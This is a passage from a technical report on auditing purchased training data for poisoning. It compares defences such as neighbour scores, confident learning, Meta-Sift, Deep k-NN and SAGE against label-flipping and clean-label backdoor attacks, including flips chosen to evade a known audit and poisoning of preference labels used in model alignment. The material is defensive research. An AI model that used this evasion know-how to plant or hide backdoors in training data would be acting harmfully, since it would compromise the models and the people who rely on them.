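| One annotator | Harder images or misunderstood instructions | Whether others make the same errors on similar images |
| One pair of classes | Overlapping or wrong definitions | Whether blinded readers confuse the same pair |
| One batch | A fault in combining files | Whether the labels match the next or previous image |
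| One week | New guidelines or tired annotators | Whether the change matches a dated revision or long shifts |

These checks can make an innocent explanation more or less likely, but a count of errors can't establish what anyone intended. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* that an attacker whose false labels come to light can dismiss them as noise. The defence is believable because it is usually true. Suppose one delivery in 200 contains an attack, 90% of attacks produce a suspicious cluster, and 5% of honest deliveries produce one too. Only about one cluster in 12 would then come from an attack. (The rates are invented, since nobody has good figures for how often vendors poison data.)

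Wrong labels on easy images are more suspicious than wrong labels on hard ones. But evidence of intent has to come mainly from sources other than the labels, such as a record of one account changing hundreds of finished labels overnight, or messages between annotators who claim not to know each other.

### Preference labels

All these tests work best when honest labellers nearly always agree, which they don't on preference labels. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had experts compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, three experts to a pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for those on the arts. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, which probably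 made the choices harder than usual. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers, and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

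This much honest disagreement hides flips very well. If two honest people agree with probability $a$, and someone flips a random share $\varphi$ of the labels, a fresh reader will agree with the file at a rate of

$$a(1-\varphi) + (1-a)\varphi = a - \varphi(2a-1).$$

With $a = 71.4\%$, flipping 5% of the labels lowers agreement to 69.3%. Detecting that drop takes about 2,800 reads at the same significance and power as before, whereas detecting 5% flipped labels on top of a 3% error rate in images would take about 100. The company would also have to know the normal agreement rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but the rate varies far more than that between topics.

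A label is stronger evidence of an attack when several blinded readers all choose the other answer, since an honest annotator is less likely to have made that error. Focusing on these clear cases will still miss flipped labels on close comparisons.

Models of annotator reliability may not distinguish an attacker from someone with unusual tastes. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid-Skene method to preferences, where annotators can choose either response or a tie. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, score annotators by how often they match it, and give comparisons less weight in training when reliable annotators disagree. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer, but an annotator with sincere minority tastes will still get a low score.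 Someone who honestly likes long answers could produce exactly the same labels as someone trying to make a model long-winded.

### What to do after a finding

The company can protect its models before it knows whether anyone meant harm. It should quarantine everything from the suspect annotator, batch or class, keep an untouched copy of the files and editing records as evidence, and stop training on the data. It should treat any model already trained on those labels with the same caution.

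Next, independent readers should relabel everything from the suspect source, because a sample can show that a source is bad without finding all its false labels. For one annotator, that means 2,000 images. If 1,500 of them have flipped labels, one reader with 92% sensitivity would miss about 120, while two such readers with independent errors would both miss only about ten. If the errors cluster in a pair of classes, the company should reread both classes across all annotators.

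Klie and colleagues list the usual remedies for poor annotation, which include retraining annotators, removing them from the project and sending batches back for correction. Sending a batch back is sensible after an honest mistake, but when tampering is possible, it gives the attacker another chance to corrupt the labels. The company should then have the corrections done elsewhere.

Relabelling keeps the images and the balance between classes, whereas deleting every mislabelled truck after the truck-to-deer attack would remove about a quarter of the trucks. But if the suspect could also alter the images, deletion is safer, because clean-label poisons would survive relabelling. Dropping one annotator's entire contribution would remove 4% of this company's data, which may be a smaller loss than the time needed to reread it.

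Replacing one person's preference label with one expert's only substitutes another opinion. The company can instead collect several new judgements for each suspect comparison or delete all comparisons from the suspect source. Deleting only the labels that readers dispute would be worse, because it would also remove honest minority preferences and teach the model that everyone agrees with the readers.

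## Using a model to choose which labels experts read

If an attacker has flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 purchased labels, about 97 of every 100 labels an expert reads in a random sample will be ones the attacker left alone. A model can instead score every label for how suspicious it looks, so that experts read the most suspicious ones first. How well this works depends mainly on whether the model was trained on the labels it is checking.

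### Four ways to score a label

The training loss is the score that takes the least computation. The company trains a classifier on the purchased data and looks up the loss on each image. If the model gives "deer" a probability of 2% on a picture labelled "deer", the loss is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. At 98%, it is about 0.02. The weakness of this score is that training is designed to lower it, so the model gradually fits the false labels too.

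Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in well-known datasets, splits the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the others and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out, so every prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that image. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the images labelled with it. If images labelled "cat" average 70% for "cat", a picture labelled "dog" that gets 80% for "cat" is probably a mislabelled cat. *MISF* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as estimating the joint distribution of recorded and true labels.

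The other two scores use positions in feature space. The neighbour score is the share of an image's $k$ most similar images that have a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i],$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the label on file. If an attacker relabels a dog as a cat, and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have the label "dog", it scores at least 0.9.

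The class-average score compares an image's features $f_i$ with $\mu_c$, the average features of all the images labelled $c$:

$$p(i) = \max_c\, (f_i \cdot \mu_c) - f_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}.$$

The dot product measures similarity. A picture labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.8 to the average dog and 0.5 to the average cat scores 0.3. An image that is closest to the average of its own class scores 0. When Dey and Islam tested the score on CIFAR-10, about 92% of images scored 0. Because false labels distort the averages slightly, Dey and Islam also tried a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recomputes the average. The trimmed version is the class-average audit in the results below.

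### The feature space matters more than the score

Dey and Islam tested the same scores on the same flipped labels in different feature spaces. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped label. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 in the feature space of a model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 in the feature space of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained on images without labels and kept frozen. Training on the poisoned labels had moved the dogs mislabelled as cats close to the real cats, so their neighbours had the same label. DINOv2 was not trained on those labels, so these dogs stayed close to other dogs in its feature space.

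Another possible explanation is that features from any classifier work poorly for this task. To check, the researchers trained the same network on the correct labels, and the AUROC was 0.995. An auditor can't use that network, because anyone who has the correct labels doesn't need an audit, but the result confirms that the false labels caused the problem.

Several older defences also search each class in the poisoned model's feature space for a separate cluster of images or an unusual direction of spread. One of them is SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues recommend as a defence against their own attack, FLIP. Dey and Islam counted how many unflipped images each method would discard to catch 90% of the 1,500 flips.

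| Method | Unflipped images lost, truck to deer | Unflipped images lost, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, frozen encoder | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The class-average audit flagged 1,419 images in total for truck to deer and 3,432 for dog to cat. The table slightly understates SPECTRE's performance because SPECTRE removes a fixed share of every class. At 20% per class, it had caught 96% of the truck-to-deer flips, more than the comparison required. SPECTRE also does much better when given the class that contains the false labels, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. On dog to cat, it then caught 83% of the flips while also removing 1,739 unflipped images.

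A company couldn't use the 90% cut-off in practice either, because finding it requires knowing which labels are false. It could instead flag every image whose neighbours mostly have other labels. On truck to deer, this rule flagged 2,981 images and caught 91.3% of the flips. On dog to cat, it flagged 2,728 and caught only 67.7%. In both cases, roughly 1,600 to 1,700 of the flagged images were unflipped, so a dataset with no flips would probably produce a list of about that length, and a long list is therefore not evidence of an attack.

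The frozen encoder processed the 50,000 images in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier. SPECTRE, by contrast, needs a model trained on the poisoned data before it can start, so the company has to train twice.

The strongest objection to these results is that DINOv2 already handles this kind of picture well. It classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy only by comparing them with their neighbours. It may not separate tumours or satellite images as cleanly, and Dey and Islam didn't test it on either.

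### What happens after retraining

Catching flips matters only if the resulting model is safer, so Dey and Islam deleted the flagged images and trained a new classifier on the rest, three times for each row of this table.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
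| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-average audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. About a quarter of the dog-to-cat attacks still worked after the audit, though some of those counted as successes were ordinary confusions of dogs with cats. A similar share of the car-to-truck and cat-to-dog attacks still worked.

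A higher detection score didn't always lead to a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method had deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with confident learning and 25.7% with class averages. AUROC depends on how a method ranks all 50,000 labels, most of which are easy to clear, while deletion affects only the top few thousand. Dey and Islam found smaller reversals, of about three percentage points, between other scores, but these may be due to chance, since repeated training runs of the same defence varied by about as much.

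An audit's results also change when the attacker knows which score the company uses. Dey and Islam gave an attacker the defender's own code and let it choose only flips that would score as unsuspicious. On dog to cat, the class-average audit, previously the best, caught 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbour score caught 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour score is harder to evade because it has only 21 possible values when $k$ is 20, so an attacker has few small improvements to exploit. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips against the class-average score but only five against the neighbour score.

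Evading the audit made the attack much less successful, though. The adapted attacks would have succeeded less than 30% of the time with no audit at all, compared with 94.7% for the attacker who ignored the audit. Deleting the flagged images lowered their success by only four or five points, to between 14% and 24%. In the truck-to-deer attack, evasion was close to impossible, because no truck had neighbours whose labels would mostly have matched "deer". By the same test, 265 dogs could have passed as cats. A stronger attacker could probably do better by designing new flips, since the one in this test only chose among FLIP's existing ones.

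Catching more flips also stopped helping beyond a certain point. Against the attacker who targeted the class-average score, one audit caught 28.4% of the flips and another caught 45.0%. The attack success rates after retraining were 24.2% and 22.2%, a difference too small to distinguish with only three training runs.

### Reading the list instead of deleting it

Dey and Islam delete the images their audits flag. If experts read those images instead, the company can correct the false labels and keep the rest.

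Experts reading images in random order would have to read about 45,000 of the 50,000 to find 90% of the flips. With the class-average list, they would read 1,419 for truck to deer and 3,432 for dog to cat. If the company only wants to know whether there are any flips, six images picked at random from the dog-to-cat list would be as likely to include one as 99 from the whole dataset, because about 39% of that list is flips.

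Having an expert read the listed images instead of deleting them also saves data. One expert with the error rates measured in the META-SIFT study would correct about 1,240 of the 1,350 flips on the dog-to-cat list and wrongly dispute about 190 of its 2,082 unflipped images. The company would therefore keep about 1,900 good images that deletion would have thrown away. The truck-to-deer list has few good labels, so the main gain there is keeping the mislabelled trucks.

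The one advantage of deletion is that it removes every flip on the list. The single expert would leave about 110 of them in place, in addition to the 150 that never made the list. Two independent readers would both miss only about nine of the listed flips. That would take 6,864 reads and leave about 550 disagreements for an adjudicator, which is still far less work than having two people read the whole dataset. If the company can't afford that, it can correct the labels that the expert disputes and delete the remaining images with the highest scores.

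Experts would also find ordinary label errors on the list. Dey and Islam count every label the attacker didn't change as clean, so some of their 2,082 "clean" images may have accidental label errors worth correcting.

A list with many flipped labels could also make readers too ready to dispute correct labels, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Mixing in images from the rest of the dataset, without telling readers which are which, would reduce this risk.

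### Naming clusters instead of reading items

LABOR, a method by Luo and colleagues, requires far less reading. A clustering algorithm first sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes, without using the labels. A person looks at fewer than 20 images from each group and names the group. The company also trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data. If the classifier's answer for an image differs from the name of the image's group, the company treats the image as poisoned and removes it.

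So few images are enough because the person only has to recognise what most of a group shows. If a share $p$ of the group belongs to its main class, the chance that most of $n$ random images do is

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p = 80\%$ and $n = 15$, this is 99.6%. The purchased set has ten classes, so one person could name all the groups after looking at about 150 images.

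Luo and colleagues designed LABOR for dirty-label poisoning. In one test, they stamped a white square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled them "airplane". After LABOR had removed 5,253 images, the attack success rate fell from 99.67% to 11.70%, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. About 500 images were poisoned, so at least nine in ten of the removed images were clean. The clustering was only 82.5% accurate, and an image put in the wrong group was likely to look poisoned. In a set of 25,000 film reviews, 250 of them poisoned, LABOR removed 576 reviews, and the attack success rate fell from 92.59% to 7.83%.

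The method should be less reliable against flipped labels. It looks for images for which the classifier has learned the false label, but a classifier trained on scattered flips may still predict the true label, and the method would then miss the flip. Comparing each group's name with the recorded label would avoid this problem, but it would also flag thousands of correctly labelled animals wherever the clustering mixes up dogs and cats. An auditor could treat LABOR's output as another list for experts to read.

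### Spending a fixed budget of reads

Some suspicious images are much more expensive to settle than others, since experts may argue about a blurred animal while agreeing at once that a truck isn't a deer. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images so that a limited number of reads corrects as many labels as possible. Their score is

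$$\Phi = -\ln p_y - \Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that a model gives to class $c$ and $y$ is the label on file. The first term is large when the model finds the label unlikely. The term in brackets is the entropy, which is large when the model is unsure what the picture shows.

Suppose two pictures are labelled "dog". For the first, the model gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, so the score is $4.61 - 0.06 = 4.55$. For the second, it gives "cat" 45%, "deer" 45% and "dog" 10%, so the score is $2.30 - 0.95 = 1.35$. Both labels look wrong, but experts should review the first picture sooner because they will probably agree on it quickly. Experts keep adding opinions on each picture until one answer has a majority. The model can then learn from the corrected labels and rank the remaining pictures again.

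Bernhardt and colleagues tested this by simulation, drawing each new opinion from the labels that real people had given the same picture. Their methods corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as choosing images at random. Even when an ordinary network chose the images, reaching 90% correct labels took 2.5 times fewer reads on everyday pictures and three times fewer on chest X-rays. In another test, 40% of the labels were wrong and there were enough reads for the top tenth of the ranking. In that tenth, 97.5% of the labels were wrong when the errors were random, and 86.8% when the errors depended on what the picture looked like.

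The researchers warn that a model can learn consistent errors and fail to flag them. An attack is an extreme case of consistent error, so the probabilities should come from a model that hasn't trained on the purchased labels. The entropy term is another weakness. It moves ambiguous pictures down the list, which would help an attacker who flips only the labels of dogs that look rather like cats.

### Language models as second readers

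A general-purpose AI model that can read text and images can relabel every item without being trained on the purchased data. Experts can then read the items where the model's label differs from the one in the file.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this on four datasets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. They averaged the answers of four language models, each given four different prompts. The models disagreed with between 17.5% and 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Two experts, who saw neither the labels nor the models' answers, then judged the disputed items. The labels were wrong on 6.2% to 21.2% of all items, so the models were mistaken in many of the disputes. Disputed labels were more likely to be wrong when the models were confident, and above 95% confidence, over two-thirds of them were wrong.

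Newer models can also suggest corrections for the errors they find. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found that about 42% of the translations in each were wrong. They had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, mark each translation as right, wrong or uncertain and propose a replacement for any it didn't mark as right. A reviewer then checked the uncertain ones first, followed by the wrong ones. The first dataset reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of it, and the second after 5%. Without the model's help, the reviewer would have had to read 76% of each.

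Those savings were measured with a simulated reviewer who makes no mistakes, and they come largely from the model's own corrections. In the second dataset, 42 of the 100 items had wrong labels, so 32 had to be fixed to reach 90% correct. Reading five items can fix at most five errors, so the model must have fixed at least 27. Such corrections are useful for repairing a dataset, but in an audit for tampering, the company should compare the model's proposed labels with those in the file before accepting them, because the pattern of false labels is evidence.

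Images are harder, at least when there are many similar classes. Guo checked ImageNet labels with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both flagged it.

| Images checked | Wrong labels caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 47% | 68% |
| Images that many classifiers get wrong | 68% | 86% |

On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the two models caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found. A company that relied on the models' results would have concluded that the collection was almost free of errors. The models would probably be better at catching a truck labelled "deer" than at catching mix-ups among ImageNet's many dog breeds, but the company should test this with seeded flips from its own data, as it would for a human reader.

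A model that catches most wrong labels saves experts little work if it also flags many correct ones. In tests by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, an older vision-language model called BLIP caught 94% to 99% of wrong labels but flagged half the correct ones.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about speakers' characteristics, annotators gave their own answers before seeing the model's, as in a blinded read. An expert later reviewed the items on which the model and the label disagreed. The labels the annotators had given were mostly right, but for most characteristics the annotators had missed about half of the cases. Reviewing disagreements with a model is a good way to find such omissions, which a tired reader can easily repeat.

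### Why a selected sample can't give the error rate

Reading the labels that differ from a model's predictions finds many errors quickly, but the share of errors among them is a poor estimate of the share in the whole dataset. Among the ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These images accounted for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

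Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, studied 736,083 retinal photographs from a Chinese screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Trained graders had labelled each photograph according to whether the patient needed a referral. A model's predictions differed from 67,225 of these labels. Ophthalmologists then examined a random sample of those photographs without seeing the graders' labels or the model's predictions.

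| Label on file | Model's answer | Disagreements in the dataset | Examined | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | Don't refer | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| Don't refer | Refer | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

Of the 3,590 labels examined, 700 (19.5%) were wrong. The researchers were right to scale each row up separately instead of applying that rate to the whole dataset. This gave about 8,900 wrong labels among all 736,083 images, an error rate of 1.2%.

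But the published figure is a minimum, because it counts all 668,858 labels that the model agreed with as correct, although nobody checked them. If 1% of them were wrong, there would be almost 6,700 more errors, and the overall rate would be 2.1%.

Reviewing only disagreements also inflates the model's measured accuracy. Every correction in the model's favour raises it, and experts never find the cases where the model shares a mistake with the label. In the retina study, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 92.1%. Neto, Montezuma and colleagues (2024), in *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides*, had a similar result. Their model agreed with the label on 819 of 900 slides of bowel tissue. Pathologists reviewed the other 81 blind and agreed with the model on 22, so its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.4%. The researchers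 report no review of the 819, so the 22 wrong labels (2.4% of the total) are a minimum.

The part of a poisoned dataset that experts don't read can be the worst part. The predictions of a model trained on flipped labels match many of those labels, so experts who read only the labels that differ from the model's predictions will miss those flips.

The remedy is to read a random sample of the items that the model didn't flag. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) does this for the labels in tests of vision-language models. It audits the suspicious items, measures the error rate in a control sample from the rest and combines the two. If a share $w$ of the dataset is on the list, the overall error rate is

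$$e = w\,e_{\text{list}} + (1-w)\,e_{\text{rest}}.$$

In the dog-to-cat example, the list has 3,432 images and the other 46,568 contain 150 flips. Suppose flawless readers check the whole list and a random 600 of the others. They would find about two flips in the control sample, which suggests that about 155 remain unread, but two finds in 600 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 560. Even if the readers found none, the Rule of Three would still allow for up to about 230.

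## How to find clean-label poisons

Clean-label poisons have correct labels, so an expert looking for them has to ask whether someone tampered with the input. Smutny (2025) phrases this as "Is this image what it ought to be?" Answering that question usually takes evidence from outside the image and far more time than checking a label. Software therefore has to choose which inputs an expert inspects, or find the poisons itself.

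### Inspecting an input for tampering

The easiest evidence to gather is a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. If whoever collected the images recorded a checksum for each one, a program can check all 50,000 purchased files within minutes and list any that were altered later. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite an attack that checksums would expose. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures, and some of the domains had expired. An attacker who bought those domains could have replaced 0.01% of the pictures, or about 40,000. But checksums can't detect a picture that a contributor poisoned before submitting it.

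If an original copy exists, the company can subtract it from the delivered picture, pixel by pixel. A Narcissus change of 16 steps out of 255 is hard to see in the picture but obvious once software multiplies the difference by ten. Resizing and compression also change pixels, so the company should first put the original through whatever processing the vendor says it used. The comparison is possible when the pictures come from a public collection or the vendor kept the camera files, but it fails if the attacker supplied the "original".

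Answers written by a language model have no original to compare them with, so it helps to record which model wrote them and what instructions it was given, because a hidden bias in that model can carry over to a student model trained on them. Logit-linear selection picks a subset of a preference dataset without changing any labels, so to detect it the company would have to compare the delivered subset with the full dataset.

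Without an original or good records, the inspector has to look for traces in the picture itself, and some traces are easier to find by comparing a group of pictures. Narcissus adds the same pattern to every picture it poisons, so averaging 25 poisoned birds can start to bring out the pattern while the birds blur together. Averaging the whole class of 5,000 would hide it, because 25 pictures would shift the average by less than a tenth of a step. The inspector therefore needs a short list of suspects before averaging. If an image has no original and shows no traces, the inspector should record it as unresolved, not as clean.

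If the company picked images at random, it would have to inspect about 5,600 of the 50,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one of 25 Narcissus images.

### Letting the neighbours vote

The neighbour comparison that finds flipped labels can also find some clean-label poisons. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) looked up the $k$ pictures closest to each training picture in feature space and removed the picture if its label wasn't the most common one among them. Suppose an attacker has altered some pictures of frogs so that they surround one aeroplane in feature space. Each poison is labelled "frog" but sits among ordinary aeroplanes. Because those aeroplanes are correctly labelled, "aeroplane" is the most common label among the poison's neighbours, and the defence removes the poison.

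The poisons also sit close to one another, so $k$ has to be large enough that most of the votes on a poison come from ordinary pictures. If there are $n$ poisons, each has at most $n-1$ others among its neighbours, which is less than half the vote whenever $k > 2n$. With five poisons and $k = 11$, at least seven of the 11 neighbours are ordinary pictures. The company won't know $n$, but Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the class size, which is 5,000 to 10,000 for the purchased set. The defence became less reliable when the target's class was less than about 70% as large as the others, but repeating that class's images until the classes were the same size fixed this.

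Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images. For the polytope attack, it removed all 510 poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks worked afterwards.

Han and colleagues got much worse results when they retested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10. They used three attacks at three strengths, with 500 poisons each time, and Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of them on average. One likely reason is that Peri and colleagues had tested only poisons from successful attacks. In the retest, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of runs without any defence, so many of its poisons probably never got close to the target. Gradient matching doesn't need its poisons to be near the target, and Deep k-NN found the fewest of its poisons. Peri and colleagues also took their features from networks trained on clean data, which a buyer may not have.

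### Why a clean reference set is fragile

Many other defences compare the data with a reference set of examples that the defender believes are clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five of these defences with reference sets that were not entirely clean.

| Defence | What the figures measure | Clean reference set | Poisons added | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisons caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
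| MNTD | AUROC for recognising backdoored models | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repairing the model | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repairing the model | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy after training on flipped labels | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

The frequency detector looks for unusual patterns in how brightness varies across a picture. When one of its 100 reference pictures was poisoned, it did far worse than deleting half the dataset at random, which would catch 50% of the poisons.

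The poisons in these tests had false labels, so a careful reader would have kept most of them out of the reference set. Clean-label poisons are much more likely to get in, though the tests don't measure how much damage they would do there. If 1% of the purchased images were poisoned and the company picked 100 at random as references, the chance of including at least one poison would be 63%. A reference set of 1,000 would contain about ten, the number that ruined MNTD. Even if the dataset had only 25 poisons, the chance of at least one being among the 1,000 would be 40%.

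Smutny's own method also depends on clean examples. For each handwritten digit, a network learns from 1,000 clean images to score how normal a new image of that digit looks. The networks caught every altered digit only when the change had a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.3. Narcissus keeps its changes below 0.07 of the brightness range, which is much smaller if Smutny's figures use the same scale. The cut-off was the average score of clean digits, so the method would probably flag about half of the clean digits too.

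### Meta-Sift: building a reference set from poisoned data

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift for a buyer who has no trusted data. It relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean images tends to do badly on poisoned ones, whatever the attack. Meta-Sift looks for the division of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do as badly as possible on the other. If $D$ is the dataset and $B$ the part used for training, it looks for

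$$\max_B \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} L(\theta_B, z), \qquad \theta_B = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

where $\theta_B$ stands for the weights of a model trained on $B$ and $L$ is its loss on an example. $B$ must contain equal numbers from each class and at least half the dataset, because the method assumes that poisons are a minority.

Nobody could try every possible division, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of putting it wholly in one part. A small second network sets this weight from the image's loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, the algorithm goes through it again in batches and does the following for each batch:

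1. It takes a trial training step, in which images with high weights count for more.
2. It adjusts the small network so that images with low weights have a high loss under the trial model.
3. It returns to the model as it was before the trial and takes the real training step with the new weights.

Meta-Sift then randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images before scoring them, because a clean image should keep its high weight under these changes. It averages the scores from several independently trained pairs of networks and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class. This took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10.

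Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under each of 12 attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. Three of the attacks were clean-label: feature collision, the label-consistent backdoor and Narcissus. Each poisoned a tenth of one class, so 100 images picked at random from that class would have included about ten poisons. One older method selected the images closest to a reconstruction of a typical member of the class. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it selected from the attacked class were poisoned, presumably because the trigger is a concentrated form of the class's features.

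The images Meta-Sift selected also worked as references for other defences. On traffic signs with a patch backdoor, the attack still succeeded 96.6% of the time after I-BAU used references drawn at random from the poisoned data. With references from Meta-Sift, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time.

Meta-Sift is reliable only for about 5% of a dataset, or 2,500 of the purchased images, which is too few to train a good classifier. It also doesn't identify the poisons, since most of the images it doesn't select are clean. Han and colleagues tried to remove poisons by deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. On CIFAR-10, this removed at most 105 of the 500 poisons on average.

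### SAGE: starting from confirmed poisons

Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, uses a small verified set that includes poisons as well as clean images. The standard set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. SAGE compares each remaining image with these 22 in the feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, which teaches the network to place pictures of the same class close together. Training takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images then takes four minutes.

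For image $i$, SAGE computes

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The result is a weighted share of poisons among the verified images, in which similar images count for more. SAGE deletes the image if the share is at least 0.5. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate.

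Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0.1 to the other 18. Its score is 0.98 with $\tau = 13$, but with $\tau = 3.5$ it is 0.53, barely enough for deletion. Han and colleagues report both values of $\tau$ for what appear to be the same settings, so anyone who reuses the method should check which one applies.

The table shows results for attacks that changed pixels by at most 16 steps. Bullseye polytope is a version of the polytope attack that puts the target near the centre of the poisons.

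| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, SAGE | Success, Deep k-NN | Poisons found by SAGE | Poisons found by Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 10% | 497 of 500 | 85 of 500 |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 496 of 500 | 176 of 500 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 10% | 480 of 500 | 39 of 500 |

Across all nine combinations of attack and strength on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and kept attack success to 5% or less. It deleted under 2% of the data, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean.

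The numbers of poisons found are better evidence than the success rates, because each rate comes from only 20 runs. A rate of 5% means one successful attack, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. In the gradient-matching row, Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack nearly stopped working. Accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, although Deep k-NN deleted only about 225 images, far too few to explain the drop. Han and colleagues may have trained the defended models differently from the undefended ones, which could have weakened the attack by itself.

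SAGE did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. The number of successful attacks fell from six in 20 runs to two, a difference that could be due to chance.

It was also weaker against clean-label backdoors. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that uses existing triggers but chooses which pictures of a class to poison. Each attack poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives attack success after each defence.

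| Attack | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE, which checks every layer of a network for abnormal activity, suppressed the backdoors best but made the model useless by cutting its accuracy to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy at 92.8% or higher, but a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still serious.

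### Where the confirmed poisons would come from

SAGE can't start until someone has confirmed at least a couple of poisons. Han and colleagues suggest that these could come from data forensics, incident response, or inspection by experts or crowdworkers. Crowdworkers seem a poor choice because the annotators in the META-SIFT study did so badly on clean-label poisons. Incident response is more plausible, because if a deployed model keeps making the same strange mistake, investigators can trace the training images that influenced it and look for their originals.

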